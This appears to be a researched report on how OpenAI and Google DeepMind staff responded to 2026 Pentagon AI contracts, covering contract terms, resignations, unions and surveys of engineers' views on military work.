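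Caitlin Kalinowski, who led OpenAI's robotics work, resigned in early March. She did not object to all military work and wrote that AI has an important role in national security. Her complaint was that surveillance of Americans without a judge's oversight and lethal weapons without human authorisation needed more deliberation than the company had given them. She described this as a problem of governance, with an announcement that came before OpenAI had defined the safeguards. Altman had by then conceded part of her case himself. Her departure is useful evidence because a dislike of defence contracts cannot explain it, but one executive's reasons do not show how many colleagues shared them. (OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers in October arose from a different dispute.)

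Some employees defended the agreement, though not always enthusiastically. Barak wrote that he would rather AI companies worked on science, health care and education than on weapons or spying, and that if someone had to do it, "I'd prefer it not to be my own company". He was glad that the intelligence agencies were excluded for now, but thought it too soon to "declare victory", and wanted the industry to measure and report the risk of AI-enabled surveillance as it does the risk of bioweapons. He also thought the public was paying too much attention to contract language, and that the real test would be the safeguards OpenAI built. That may be right for an engineer who can inspect the safeguards, but most people outside the company can see only the contract language.

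Altman met the staff again on 3 March, four days after the deal, and put more emphasis on the elected-government argument. "You do not get to make operational decisions", he said, according to NDTV's *Sam Altman Tells Staff OpenAI Has No Say Over Pentagon Decisions*. He said the department would listen to OpenAI's technical expertise but did not want its opinion on whether a military action was a good idea. This is compatible with what he had said on 27 February, since declining a task is different from running an operation. But the message to staff had shifted from how much control OpenAI would keep to how little say it would have.

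### What customers did

Some customers responded by deleting the app. *ChatGPT Uninstalls Surge Amidst Deal With US Department of War* (Lee, 2026) presents estimates from the market research firm Sensor Tower. US uninstalls of ChatGPT rose 295 percent from Friday 27 February to Saturday 28 February, and from that Saturday to the following Tuesday they averaged about three times their level in the previous 30 days. New US downloads fell 13 percent on Saturday and another 5 percent on Sunday, and one-star reviews rose 775 percent on Saturday.

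The effect on use was smaller. ChatGPT's daily users in the United States fell 13 percent on Saturday, but Sensor Tower put them only 2 percent below the previous week, so much of the drop may have been an ordinary weekend lull. Website visits fell more, by 17 percent week over week. ChatGPT's mobile audience was still 60 times as large as Claude's.

The timing also makes the figures harder to interpret. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Defends Pentagon Deal, Claims Safety Exceeds Anthropic’s* noted that President Trump announced air strikes on Iran less than a day after Altman announced the deal. Some people who deleted ChatGPT that Saturday may have been reacting to the new war as much as to the deal, and few of them can have compared the contract's clauses.

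ChatGPT uninstalls were 413 percent above the previous year's level in March and 132 percent above it in April, according to Sensor Tower figures in Shopifreaks' *ChatGPT uninstalls jump 132% year over year in April* (2026). The yearly comparison exaggerates the boycott because an app with more users will normally have more uninstalls, but the fall from March to April suggests that the initial anger was fading.

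Claude kept more of its gains than a brief protest would explain. Apptopia's *Gen AI Chatbots* (2026) put Claude's share of daily users among seven leading apps at roughly 4 percent in February and 10 percent in March, and Apptopia then reported 13.1 percent for April. But Claude's share of chatbot referrals to other websites fell from 2.91 percent in March to 2.66 percent in April (TechRadar (2026), citing Statcounter). New users may have stayed because they liked the product, whatever first brought them to it.

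ChatGPT's share was already falling before the deal. Apptopia put it at almost 52 percent about six months before its April report, 45.3 percent in January and 38.7 percent in March. The decline steepened around the time of the boycott, then nearly stopped, with the share at 38.1 percent in April. Competition from Google's Gemini and others accounts for some of the decline. In absolute terms, OpenAI hardly suffered. The American Bazaar reported that ChatGPT had more than 1.1 billion monthly users in June, compared with 245 million for Claude.

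### Whether the protest worked

The protest changed the contract, or at least the wording that OpenAI says it signed. Critics had pointed out that the February text left purchased data unprotected, and within three days the company had negotiated a sentence about it. Altman said that "there was so much focus on this" that OpenAI wanted to make the point especially clear. Without the criticism, he probably would not have reopened a deal he had just announced.

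It is less clear that employees' voice, in Hirschman's sense, led to the amendment. Customers were also leaving, which is exit, and lawyers with no connection to the company had made the most precise objections. Employees were probably an important audience, since Altman explained himself to them first, in an internal post he later made public, and Kahn thought some of the weekend's public defence seemed aimed at them. Drafts of the amendment, with the messages between Altman and his managers that weekend, would show whether he was more worried about losing researchers or subscribers.

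The Pentagon may also have given up little by agreeing to the change. An official told Axios that the added language showed the dispute "was never about 'mass surveillance' in the first place". If the department had no plans to monitor Americans with OpenAI's models, it could give the company a reassuring sentence without changing its plans. It kept the any-lawful-use clause and the conditions on the weapons ban, which it cared about more, although Gao and others had criticised both. Unlike Google's employees in 2018, who got their company to leave a contract, OpenAI's critics got only a better clause, and the contract continued.

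Speaking up therefore achieved something, which may encourage others to do it. But to judge OpenAI's safety culture, it would be more useful to know how managers later treated the employees who publicly criticised the deal, and whether researchers with doubts about the next contract saw its terms before the announcement.

### The "minimal refusal rates" document

In September 2026, the papers obtained by The Intercept raised the possibility that OpenAI had agreed to something quite different from what it told its staff. One document, labelled P00003, was an updated version of the 2025 prototype agreement. It provided for "OpenAI Mission Models", defined as models "designed for national security use cases" that "have minimal refusal rates". A separate paper, which OpenAI and the government signed on 6 February, recorded their agreement to an expanded version of the prototype agreement, also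 labelled P00003. Three weeks later, Altman told employees that the government would not force a model to do a task it had refused.

OpenAI and the Pentagon deny that the phrase was in the final contract. Evans told The Intercept that OpenAI "has never agreed" to such language and had rejected it in a draft.

The government's account changed several times. The Intercept had asked only for final, signed contracts, and none of the documents it received was marked as a draft. A Justice Department lawyer representing the Pentagon confirmed that the document was the signed version. Within hours, after The Intercept had contacted OpenAI, the lawyer withdrew this confirmation and said the department needed more time. A Pentagon official, Trevor Tiedeman, suggested that there "might be some stray voltage or wires crossing", promised a full explanation and then stopped replying. Days later the lawyer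 said the document was not the final version and the correct one would follow, but gave no date. The correct version does not appear to have become public.

A clerical mistake is quite possible, since an office releasing hundreds of pages can easily attach the wrong draft to a signature page. But the denials differ in scope. Evans's covers every contract OpenAI has ever signed with the department, while the Pentagon's spokesperson said only that the phrase "does not appear in any active Department of War contract with OpenAI". That would also be true if an early February version had contained the phrase and a later one had replaced it. The signed P00003, with the relevant paragraph left visible, would show whether the phrase was in it.

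Even if the clause was signed, the word "minimal" is ambiguous. The public version of ChatGPT refuses to help prioritise targets for air strikes, and a model that refused every request mentioning a weapon would be useless to an army. "Minimal" could mean only removing needless refusals of that kind. Heidy Khlaaf, the former OpenAI safety engineer, thought it more likely meant "little or no safeguards". Under either reading, the department could have cited the clause in a dispute whenever OpenAI's filters blocked a request.

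The same problem affects the clauses that OpenAI published itself. An accurate quotation can show that a contract contains certain words, but not whether other parts of the contract weaken them. Contracts often contain definitions, exceptions and a rule about which section prevails when two conflict, and any of these could change the effect of a quoted sentence. Bullock said that nobody could judge the limits without the whole contract. OpenAI replied that government rules prevented it from publishing the rest because the system is classified. That may be so, although the Pentagon has since released parts of the contract papers as part of a court case.

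Excerpts from a contract are better evidence that a company has exaggerated its limits than that its promises hold. OpenAI chose which terms to publish in February, while critics were accusing it of having no real limits, so it had good reason to quote its strongest ones. The weapons ban it quoted depends on the Pentagon's own policy. That was probably the strongest ban in the contract, unless secrecy rules prevented OpenAI from publishing a stronger one.

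## Google and DeepMind: from the dropped weapons pledge to the classified contract

In April 2026, about two months after OpenAI accepted similar terms, Google agreed to let the Pentagon use its Gemini models on classified networks for any lawful purpose. The decision was hard to reconcile with earlier promises. Google's AI laboratory, DeepMind, had reportedly joined the company on condition that nobody would use its technology for military purposes, and some of its leaders had personally pledged not to support autonomous weapons. More than 600 employees asked Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, to refuse the contract, but Google confirmed the agreement the next day.

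### What DeepMind's leaders had promised

Google bought DeepMind, a London start-up, in 2014. Alex Turner's *I tried to stop Google DeepMind's Pentagon deal. Then I quit* quotes DeepMind co-founder Demis Hassabis as saying that, under the sale agreement, "no technology coming out of DeepMind" would serve military or intelligence purposes. Neither side appears to have published the agreement, so outsiders cannot tell how long the condition lasted or who could enforce it.

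In 2018 DeepMind, Hassabis and Jeff Dean, later Google's chief scientist, signed a public pledge to "neither participate in nor support" developing, making, trading or using lethal autonomous weapons. The pledge was much narrower than the 2014 condition because it allowed any weapon that a person controls. It was also a personal promise, so Google cannot withdraw Dean's signature by rewriting its company principles. Google's AI principles, published the same year after the Maven protest, covered weapons in general but left room for other military work. Because these promises covered different things, Google could break one while keeping another.

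Google's work for Israel tested the broadest of them. In 2021 Google and Amazon signed Project Nimbus, a $1.2 billion contract to build data centres in Israel and provide cloud services to public bodies there. The contract forbade both companies to shut down their services or deny them to particular government entities, according to *The Google Whistleblower Taking on Big Tech Over Its Role in Gaza* (Breese, 2026). Google had apparently agreed in advance not to do what Microsoft did in 2025, when it cut off part of the Israeli military.

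Google used the limited-use argument to defend Nimbus, saying that the work was "not directed at highly sensitive or classified military workloads". But training materials leaked in 2022 listed face detection and object tracking among the AI tools available to Israeli departments, including the defence ministry. Both accounts can be accurate, because Google was describing the contract's purpose rather than everything the customer could do with it. Neither the statement nor the leaked materials show how the ministry used the tools.

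In April 2024 Google fired 28 employees after a protest against Nimbus. DeepMind staff also wrote to their leaders that year. According to TechRadar's *Google DeepMind workers protest over US military and defense contracts*, their letter named no particular war but linked to reports that the Israeli military was using AI for surveillance and targeting. They asked for a review of how military customers used DeepMind's technology and for a new body to govern such use. This request was more modest than the one in the Maven letter, since a governing body might have approved some military work. Google took no decisive action in response.

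### The February 2025 change

On 4 February 2025 Google removed its promises not to pursue weapons or surveillance that violates internationally accepted norms. Hassabis co-wrote the post announcing the change. It argued that democracies should lead in AI and cited "a global competition taking place for AI leadership", as quoted in The Next Web's *Google’s AI researchers told management to refuse classified military work*. Google replaced its list of banned uses with a promise to weigh benefits against risks. Human Rights Watch and Amnesty International condemned the change.

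This argument about rivals could justify arming a democratic government. It is a much weaker reason for dropping the surveillance promise, because respect for norms on surveillance is part of what is supposed to distinguish democracies from their rivals. Google may have wanted to remove a phrase it had never defined, but it could have kept the promise and defined the phrase.

In an interview after the update, Hassabis said that "nothing's changed about our principles". Turner pointed out the contradiction in an internal channel and later wrote that Hassabis's claim and the announcement could not both be true. Turner is right if the claim is taken literally, because Google had deleted specific promises, but Hassabis may have meant that the company's underlying values were the same. Even so, an employee could compare a proposed contract with the old list and say whether Google was breaking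 its word, but nobody can do that with a promise to weigh benefits against risks, because the company does the weighing.

### What staff heard in 2026

Google had been rebuilding its defence business for years by then. In December 2022 it won a share of a $9 billion Pentagon cloud contract, along with Amazon, Microsoft and Oracle. The Pentagon launched GenAI.mil with Google's Gemini chatbot in December 2025, and in March 2026 Google supplied the department's three million personnel with AI agents for tasks such as summarising meetings and building budgets. If the 2014 condition was still in force, Google had already broken it with these unclassified services, because DeepMind builds Gemini.

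Emil Michael, the Pentagon under secretary who negotiated with Anthropic and OpenAI, told Bloomberg in March that the department would start with unclassified work, where most of its users were, and then move to classified and top-secret work. He said it was already talking to Google about this.

Google's managers gave their own staff less detail. Sofia Liguori, a research engineer at DeepMind, told Bloomberg that managers mainly responded to employees' worries by encouraging them to trust the leadership to sign good contracts. "But it's all left very broad", she said. Turner says that senior managers told him throughout March that Google would not sign an "all lawful use" deal, and that he wrote a memo explaining why he thought it would. If he remembers correctly, the managers were wrong within weeks, though they may have believed what they told him.

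After the deal became public, Google told staff in a memo that it "proudly" worked with the American military and planned to continue. An unnamed DeepMind researcher, quoted by Fortune's Beatrice Nolan, said the closest Google came to answering employees' concerns was a memo on responsible AI and military partnerships that did not explicitly acknowledge the agreement. The researcher said many colleagues still hadn't heard of the deal and that it felt as if Google had made it "in the dark". Google did not respond to Fortune before publication.

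The complaint about this memo, as with Maven, was that Google left things out, though an employee who checked it might find nothing false in it. The omission was harder to excuse after Google's head of cloud admitted to a "trust issue" in 2018.

### The terms of the contract

The agreement extended an existing contract and gave the military's own software API access to Gemini on classified networks. It permitted use for "any lawful government purpose", according to The Next Web's *Google signed the Pentagon’s classified AI deal*.

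One sentence covered the uses employees feared most. It said Gemini was not meant for, and "should not be used for", mass surveillance within the United States or autonomous weapons, including target selection, "without appropriate human oversight and control". Legal experts told Nolan that this wording did not oblige the Pentagon to do anything. "Should not" is advice, and the reported text did not define "appropriate". The sentence could also be read as allowing mass surveillance of Americans with proper human supervision. It does mention target selection, which OpenAI's red lines do not, so it would have been stricter than OpenAI's on that point if Google had made it binding.

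Google also gave up the means to enforce its advice. Turner wrote on X that the company "affirms it can't veto usage" and had agreed to modify its safety filters when the government asked. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI read this as obliging Google to remove any safeguard that stopped the government from doing something lawful.

Bullock thought Google's terms were weaker than OpenAI's. He said OpenAI's contract seemed to guarantee that the government would not use its models for certain kinds of mass domestic surveillance, but "even that contractual guarantee is not present in Google's deal". He also had not seen a clause in OpenAI's contract about removing filters, but he cautioned that the unpublished parts of that contract might undermine its assurances. The comparison is biased in OpenAI's favour because OpenAI chose which clauses to show, while Google's terms came out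 through the press.

The organisers of the employee letter told AFP that Google had proposed language to prevent both uses, while the Pentagon insisted on "all lawful uses" (*600 Google staff urge CEO to reject classified military AI contract*, 2026). The advisory sentence appears to be what remained of that proposal.

Nolan noted that Google could also defend the deal by pointing out that OpenAI, xAI and others had accepted similar terms and that refusing carried serious legal and business risks. By May the Pentagon had named Google among eight companies with classified-network agreements, according to EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Resignations Put Pentagon AI Oversight Under Scrutiny* (2026). The risk argument is the more persuasive of the two, given what had happened to Anthropic. It explains why Google signed but offers no reassurance about how the military will use Gemini.

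According to Turner, managers also reassured staff that the military would get "only API access". On a commercial service, the supplier can screen requests because they pass through its own computers. But The Next Web reported that Google could not see requests or answers on classified networks cut off from the internet. Turner guessed that Google would place its servers inside the military's own network. API access does mean that Google is not building a custom weapon, but it doesn't ensure that Google can tell whether someone else is using Gemini in one.

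### The drone contest Google left

On the day Google confirmed the contract, Bloomberg reported that the company had dropped out of a $100 million Pentagon contest. The contestants were developing technology that would let commanders direct swarms of autonomous drones by voice, turning a word such as "left" into instructions for the aircraft. Google had advanced in the competition but told the government on 11 February that it would not continue. It officially blamed a lack of "resourcing", but records Bloomberg reviewed showed that the decision followed an internal ethics review.

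Companies usually exaggerate their principles, but in this case Google concealed one. It may have wanted to avoid being accused again of abandoning the military while the Pentagon was already pressing Anthropic. The concealment did harm inside the company, because employees who doubted that anyone still reviewed military work could not learn that a review had just counted against a project.

The episode is good evidence that Google kept some limits when it rewrote its principles. But the reviewers could object to the swarm because they knew what it was for. When they approve general access to Gemini for any lawful purpose, they may never learn how it is later used.

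### Turner's attempt to stop the deal

Turner worked at DeepMind on AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals people intend. His account of the months before the deal is the most detailed any employee has published. It is also the testimony of one participant, who lost the argument and criticizes nearly everyone who declined to help him.

In January, after Department of Homeland Security officers killed at least two people, he first tried to stop Google from selling cloud services to the relevant parts of that department. In late February, as the Pentagon threatened Anthropic, he turned to military contracts. He posted in a DeepMind discussion channel that the law would permit mass surveillance and autonomous weapons, and more than 125 colleagues responded with a heart. Within a day or two he had about 250 signatures on a petition to Dean.

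Turner had decided that another mass petition to Pichai would fail. He thought Google could replace a hundred ordinary engineers but not a few leading researchers, and Dean helped lead the Gemini project. In March, an organiser of the court brief supporting Anthropic encouraged Turner to ask Dean to sign it. Turner did, and Dean signed. Over lunch later that month, Turner proposed that Dean head a new body to review contracts. Turner has said nothing about Dean's side of the conversation except that Dean did not take up the idea.

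The body was part of a 25-page proposal that Turner wrote in his own time. The proposal would have ruled out autonomous targeting without human control while allowing uses such as missile defence. Google's chief scientist would have chosen the reviewers, and the cloud division would have had two of the seven seats. Their advice would have stayed private, but a yearly report to AI staff would have disclosed any cases where managers overruled it. Turner wanted to discourage Google from ignoring the reviewers, but without giving them a veto.

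On 1 April Turner sent the proposal directly to Hassabis, who told him to have two senior policy staff evaluate it. They passed him to junior colleagues, who seemed enthusiastic but warned that an answer would take months. The senior staff never gave him an answer. He learned of the deal at 11:45 one night from a group on Signal, a messaging app. He left DeepMind on 9 June without another job.

Other evidence supports parts of Turner's account. The New York Times reported the petition, the court brief is public, and the researcher who spoke to Nolan also described a lack of internal communication about the deal. Turner is the only source for the private exchanges with Hassabis and the policy staff. Their silence could mean they wanted the proposal to fail, or that they were busy and thought it unrealistic. Turner concedes that the Pentagon would have refused his terms, but argues that Google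 could then have turned down the deal.

His conclusions about Dean are less certain than his account of events. He believes Dean could have stopped the deal by threatening to leave, and infers from the lack of binding terms that Dean never made the threat. That inference assumes the threat would have worked. Pichai might have chosen to lose Dean rather than fight the government, and outsiders would then have seen the same contract.

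Turner also argued that the 2018 pledge required Dean and Hassabis to resign once Google gave up its power to restrict uses. A signer could answer that selling a general model does not amount to supporting a weapon, and that no one has shown Gemini controlling one. The DeepMind researcher told Nolan that current models were too slow and too large to run on a drone. The word "support" can be read either way. But Turner would also have accepted a public explanation of why staying was consistent with the pledge, or an admission that the signer no longer stood by it. That was reasonable to ask of people who had made the promise publicly.

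Turner was hardest on Hassabis's version of the influence argument. Hassabis told his biographer that he had first wanted to make AI safe in a way that required no trust, and had later put his energy "into creating real trust" and keeping a seat "at the table". Turner asked what this had achieved. The contract contained no binding concession on the uses that worried staff, which fairly counts against the argument. The drone contest may support it, although nothing published shows that Hassabis influenced that decision.

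### Who left, and why

René Mayrhofer, a director who worked on Android security, also resigned over the contract, calling his decision "unavoidable". The headline of Collins (2026), *Google Management Has Lost Its Moral Compass*, came from his criticism. Andreas Kirsch, a DeepMind researcher, said he was "ashamed" of the deal, as People Matters reported, but was still at the company that summer.

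Liguori objected to Google's work for Israel as well as for the Pentagon. She had joined DeepMind in 2023 to work on saving energy in electricity grids, and told Breese she came to think of this as "building the nice face of the devil". When she returned from maternity leave in August 2025, she asked to discuss Nimbus at a team meeting, but a senior manager refused. She then posted news articles in internal channels. She said Google deleted those containing the word "genocide", citing a policy against "aggressive language".

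A Google DeepMind engineer stopped working the day after the Pentagon contract became public, using sick leave and holiday, and resigned on 20 October. *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract* (Biddle, 2026) quotes her farewell letter, in which she wrote that she no longer believed the technology would "have a net positive impact on society". Her doubts had spread from the military contracts to the laboratory's central promise. She also attributed them to the race to deploy AI agents, so the contract was not the only cause.

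None of these people complained mainly that Google had lied to them. Turner came closest when he criticized Hassabis, but he said he could not continue because of the signing itself. An accurate announcement in March would probably have led some of them to resign earlier rather than stay.

Few employees have resigned publicly. In October, EconoTimes cited a BBC report that other staff had left or were preparing to leave, but gave no number. Some employees may have stayed because of their contracts. According to heise online's *Google pays AI employees to do nothing for a year*, some DeepMind staff in Britain cannot join a competitor for up to a year after leaving, though Google keeps paying them. A year away sets a researcher back in a field that moves this fast, even on full salary.

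On 5 August, Google announced that Hassabis would give up the title of chief executive at DeepMind and become chairman. Moments later, Dean and several other senior researchers announced that they were leaving. Dean's departure is the most famous and the easiest to misread, because no public evidence ties it to the contract. Turner welcomed it as consistent with the pledge but acknowledged the lack of evidence.

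*The end of an era at Google DeepMind* (Sen, 2026) describes a broader decline in morale, based on Fortune's interviews with three current employees and one former employee. They mentioned delayed models, high-profile exits and a "bruising internal fight over defense contracts". Insiders were also wondering whether Google had lost its way in the AI race. That doubt could lead people to leave regardless of their views on military work, and four people's accounts cannot show how much each problem contributed to the decline.

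Google also moved its 90-person AI responsibility team out of DeepMind that month and into its global affairs department. Blueprint for Free Speech's *Google shakeup sparks fears over AI safety* reported concerns that the team would lose access, independence and some of its ability to detect threats. Nothing published links the move to the contract either. It may matter more to DeepMind's safety culture than any one resignation, because people who look for dangers in a model need to work closely with those who build it.

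### The union and the lifetime gag

Some staff tried to gain more power without leaving. On 5 May, DeepMind employees in Britain asked Google to recognise two unions, the Communication Workers Union (CWU) and Unite, partly to stop the Israeli and American militaries from using their technology. Foxglove's *Google facing court for retaliation against Gaza whistleblower* (2026) reported that 98 percent of CWU members at DeepMind who voted had backed the request. These voters had already joined a union, so the result is weak evidence of what other staff wanted.

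Google rejected the move by DeepMind's UK staff to unionise on 20 May but agreed to talks through a public mediation body, according to Alliance News' *Google rejects DeepMind UK staff move to unionise, offers talks* (2026). A spokesperson said the request was to bargain over "pay, hours and holiday". Recognition on those terms would not give staff a formal say in military contracts, but it would give them representatives who could raise the subject. In November another union, Prospect, won the right to speak to Google's British staff, days after new rules on workplace access took effect (Law360's *Google Inks Deal With Prospect Union Under New UK Rules*).

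Foxglove, a campaign group, also publicised a legal claim by an engineer whom Google had dismissed. The engineer alleges discrimination based on a belief that no one should be complicit in war crimes, and told the group that Google "fired me for stating the obvious". This is the engineer's account, and a court has yet to decide the case, but colleagues may decide whether to speak up before it rules.

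A dispute in November affected safety warnings more directly. International Business Times UK's *Google Researchers Protest Lifetime Gag They Say Could Silence Criticism* (2026) reported that DeepMind employees challenged a contract clause that banned them for life from disparaging the company. They warned that it could silence people who knew about AI risks. The clause would cover a researcher who leaves after finding a dangerous flaw in a model as well as one who leaves over Gaza. Liguori had spoken publicly despite the clause, and said she had worried less about being dismissed than about "being sued by Google".

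A Google executive then told British staff that the company would not enforce the clause against former employees who criticised it. Google had also changed the contracts of new recruits, but the older contracts remained in dispute, according to Radar Digital's *Google DeepMind* (2026). A promise not to enforce the clause protects staff less than deleting it would, since a later executive could change the policy. Staff had good reason to want the promise in writing, because Google had just dropped its pledge on weapons.

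### Why the protest failed

The 2018 Maven signers said that Google should not be in the business of war. The April 2026 signers instead wrote that AI systems "can centralize power and that they do make mistakes", as quoted in Bloomberg's *Google Staff Urge Pichai to Refuse Classified Military AI Work* (2026). They asked Google to refuse classified work because the company could not see or stop harmful uses there. Someone who supports the armed forces could agree with that reasoning, so the letter could appeal to more people. More than 20 directors and vice presidents signed it.

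But only about a thousand people eventually signed, compared with 4,000 to 5,000 (sources differ) in 2018, when the company was smaller. A third of the early signers withheld their names for fear of retaliation, and Nolan's source said some colleagues did not know the letter existed. Google's closure of internal mailing lists after Maven probably made organising harder. The number of signers alone cannot explain the result, because Google confirmed the deal a day after receiving the letter, before anyone could know how many would sign.

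The letter may have come too late to matter, but Google's leaders had known about the opposition for two months. About 800 Google employees had signed the February letter supporting Anthropic's limits, and more than 100 at DeepMind had separately demanded that nobody use their research or models for weapons development or autonomous targeting.

Laura Nolan, the engineer who resigned over Maven, thought that layoffs and cost-cutting had weakened employees across the industry. This is plausible for most engineers but less so for leading AI researchers, whom Google was paying not to join competitors. They had plenty of leverage, but apart from Dean's signature on the court brief, there is little public evidence that the most senior of them used it against Google's own deal.

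The type of product also made the classified contract harder for staff to block. In 2018, nine engineers could delay military business by refusing to build a security feature. The classified contract mainly gave the Pentagon access to a model that thousands of people had already built for general use, so no small team could stop it by refusing a task, and staff would have had to stop improving Gemini altogether.

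Refusing had also become much riskier for Google. In 2018, Google risked criticism in Washington and the loss of future contracts. By April 2026, the government had blacklisted Anthropic, in which Google was investing up to $40 billion, for refusing similar terms. Protest may have added to the pressure on Google. The New York Times reported in March that some officials hesitated to rely on Google because it had left Maven and its researchers had signed the brief for Anthropic. This gave Google a reason to prove that it would not back out again.

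The most likely explanation for the contract is that Google's leaders had already decided to become a major military supplier, and that Anthropic's punishment made them accept weaker terms than they had asked for. Fear of the government cannot explain why Google wanted the work, because it had won its share of the Pentagon's cloud contract in 2022 and dropped its weapons pledge in February 2025, a year before the threats against Anthropic. The missing pledge doesn't explain much by itself either, since Google had no written ban on weapons when employees defeated Maven. Employees in 2026 were asking Google to reverse its strategy, a much larger request than in 2018, when they asked it to give up a small contract that had become a nuisance. The concession on the lifetime gag fits this explanation, because Google could make it without giving up any business or angering the Pentagon.

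## What surveys and experiments show about hiring and trust

About a thousand people signed the 2026 letter at Google, but nobody has published what the rest of the staff thought. No published study seems to have tracked staff at an AI company over the course of a military deal, so the evidence comes from older surveys of engineers, experiments on other kinds of organisation and polls of the public.

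### What AI professionals say about military work

In spring 2020, two years after the Maven protest, researchers at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) emailed about 4,000 people with AI skills at American companies to ask whether they felt negative, neutral or positive about working on an AI project with Pentagon funding. *"Cool Projects" or "Expanding the Efficiency of the Murderous American War Machine?"* (Aiken, Kagan and Page, 2020) reports that of the 160 who replied, 38 percent felt positive, nearly 40 percent neutral and less than a quarter negative.

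People's willingness to work on a project depended on its purpose. The researchers gave each person one randomly chosen description of a contract that their employer might bid for. Eighty-six percent (18 of 21) were willing to help predict extreme weather for American disaster relief. Forty-two percent (8 of 19) were willing to work on augmented-reality headsets that would make American soldiers more effective in battle, much like the product that Microsoft employees had protested against a year earlier. With so few answers, the true figure for the headsets could be anywhere from about 20 to 67 percent, but the overall gap between humanitarian and battlefield work was statistically significant.

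Changing the customer had less effect. Describing the project as a joint effort with American allies made no significant difference. But among American agencies, respondents mostly liked the Navy and the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, and disliked the Department of Homeland Security, which handles immigration enforcement.

None of the CSET descriptions involved an autonomous weapon. The RAND Corporation, a research institute that does much of its work for the Pentagon, asked about those in a survey of 1,178 software engineers between December 2020 and April 2021. CSET's *DOD and the U.S. Tech Sector Relationship*, which later compared the two surveys, reports that 71 percent of RAND's respondents were uncomfortable with AI that used lethal force unsupervised. Respondents were "overwhelmingly comfortable" with uses such as auditing accounts and improving battlefield supply chains. At three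 large software companies, at least a third were uncomfortable with lethal uses of AI, according to Executive Gov (2022). Few respondents overall were pacifists, since nearly 90 percent thought military force would be justified to defend the United States and its NATO allies.

Machine-learning researchers in a 2019 academic survey made a similar distinction. They overwhelmingly opposed colleagues' work on lethal autonomous weapons but objected much less to other military projects, especially logistics.

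Very few people answered the two larger mailings. The response rate was 4 percent for CSET (its later comparison gives 164 replies and a rate of 1.4 percent) and 1.1 percent for RAND. People who strongly dislike the Pentagon may have been less likely to reply than others, or more likely. Aiken and colleagues tried an invitation that didn't mention national security, and about the same share answered, which is slight evidence that the topic didn't skew who replied.

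A bigger problem is that both surveys predate ChatGPT, the war in Gaza and the Pentagon's break with Anthropic. The most recent large survey of researchers to touch on the subject appears to be *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026), whose 4,260 respondents answered in the summer of 2024. They were much less enthusiastic about government funding for military AI than for health care or education, but someone with that preference might still accept a defence job. More than three-quarters of them worked at universities or research organisations, so their answers are also weak evidence about the staff of OpenAI or Google.

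### Which arguments reach the doubters

Aiken and colleagues also asked what would make people more willing to take Pentagon work, and several of the options match arguments that companies use. A growing threat from foreign adversaries, the basis of the rival argument, would sway 40 percent of those who already felt positive but only 9 percent (3 of 33) of those who felt negative. Administrative or non-combat work, the basis of the limited-use argument, would sway 25 percent of the positive group and 45 percent of the negative group.

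If that pattern still holds, an executive who talks about China mostly persuades employees who were already inclined to agree. The limited-use argument appeals to the doubters, but a leaked contract can disprove it more easily than any other argument, as Google found when it called Maven small and non-offensive. Companies are therefore most tempted to use it on the employees who would mind most if it proved false.

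The argument that rival countries are building AI weapons does better with the general public. In a 2025 Gallup survey of 3,128 American adults, 39 percent supported developing AI-enabled weapons and 48 percent opposed it. Support rose to 53 percent when respondents were asked to suppose that another country was building them, according to Axios' *Many oppose AI weapons — until China builds them* (2025).

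The evidence on safeguards is mixed. About 40 percent of the CSET respondents said that a stronger Pentagon commitment to safety or privacy would make them more willing. But the department had adopted ethical principles for AI only weeks before the survey began, and 67 percent of respondents were not at all familiar with them. When the researchers gave them a link to the principles and asked again, more than half said the principles made no difference, and nearly all the others said they were more willing.

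Neither survey tested the elected-government argument directly. The argument may not persuade many researchers, because two-thirds of respondents to O'Donovan and colleagues' survey agreed that the people who create AI systems should be held responsible for their effects. Someone who believes this can still want elected officials to command the army, but probably won't accept that the supplier's responsibility ends at the sale.

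The CSET survey also suggests why managers might misjudge the mood of their staff. When asked about a bid for battlefield work, respondents most often said they would avoid working on the project. Very few in any group said they would resign, protest in public or speak out against the company by name. A firm could therefore struggle to staff a project even if nobody had petitioned against it. However, these were predictions about a hypothetical contract, and people may do more or less than they predicted when their own job is at stake.

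More than 75 percent of Aiken and colleagues' respondents trusted their own employer at least a fair amount to develop AI in the public interest, while only a minority trusted American technology companies in general. RAND seems to have found the opposite. *La inteligencia artificial (IA) es clave para el ejército de EEUU*, a reposting of its key findings, lists "low levels of trust in leaders—even their own". Both results may be right, because employees can trust the people they work with every day and still doubt the chief executive. A staff survey about military work would need to ask about colleagues and the chief executive separately.

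### Firms that stay away for other reasons

Companies sometimes avoid the Pentagon for reasons other than ethics. Bowne surveyed business decision-makers at AI firms, then interviewed some of them to understand their answers. They generally saw the Pentagon as an attractive customer, but he concluded that its contract law and purchasing procedures were among the most significant obstacles to working with it. Commercial firms wanted quick awards and negotiable terms, while the traditional process involved fixed requirements and unfamiliar rules.

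Bowne serves in the American armed forces, which may have affected what executives were willing to tell him about ethics. He also asked the people who decide whether to bid, who may be more relaxed about the work than the engineers who would do it. But the engineers in the CSET survey also had practical complaints, about paperwork, security clearances and limits on publishing. Those who viewed the Pentagon positively complained more about clearances and underfunded projects than those who viewed it negatively, whose main concern was how the military would use their work. Simpler contracts would therefore mainly help to recruit people who already had no moral objection.

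The distinction between contract rules and ethics has also become less clear since Bowne finished his thesis in 2023. The any-lawful-use clause is a procurement rule, but Anthropic refused it on ethical grounds. If a new survey listed "contract terms" and "ethical concerns" as separate answers, that refusal could fit under either.

### What experiments show about broken principles

These surveys measure opinions about the work itself. The best evidence on the effect of a company's statements comes from experiments in which researchers control what each participant hears.

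In *Corporate Hypocrisy* (2009), the marketing scholars Tillmann Wagner, Richard Lutz and Barton Weitz tested whether the order of a company's statements and actions affects how people judge it. Participants learned of a company's stated commitment to social responsibility and of conduct that contradicted it. They judged the company more hypocritical when it made the statement before the conduct than when it made the statement after the conduct was known. A contradicted statement could even leave the company worse off than saying nothing. In a further experiment, perceived hypocrisy fell when the company prepared people for possible bad news, whichever order the events came in.

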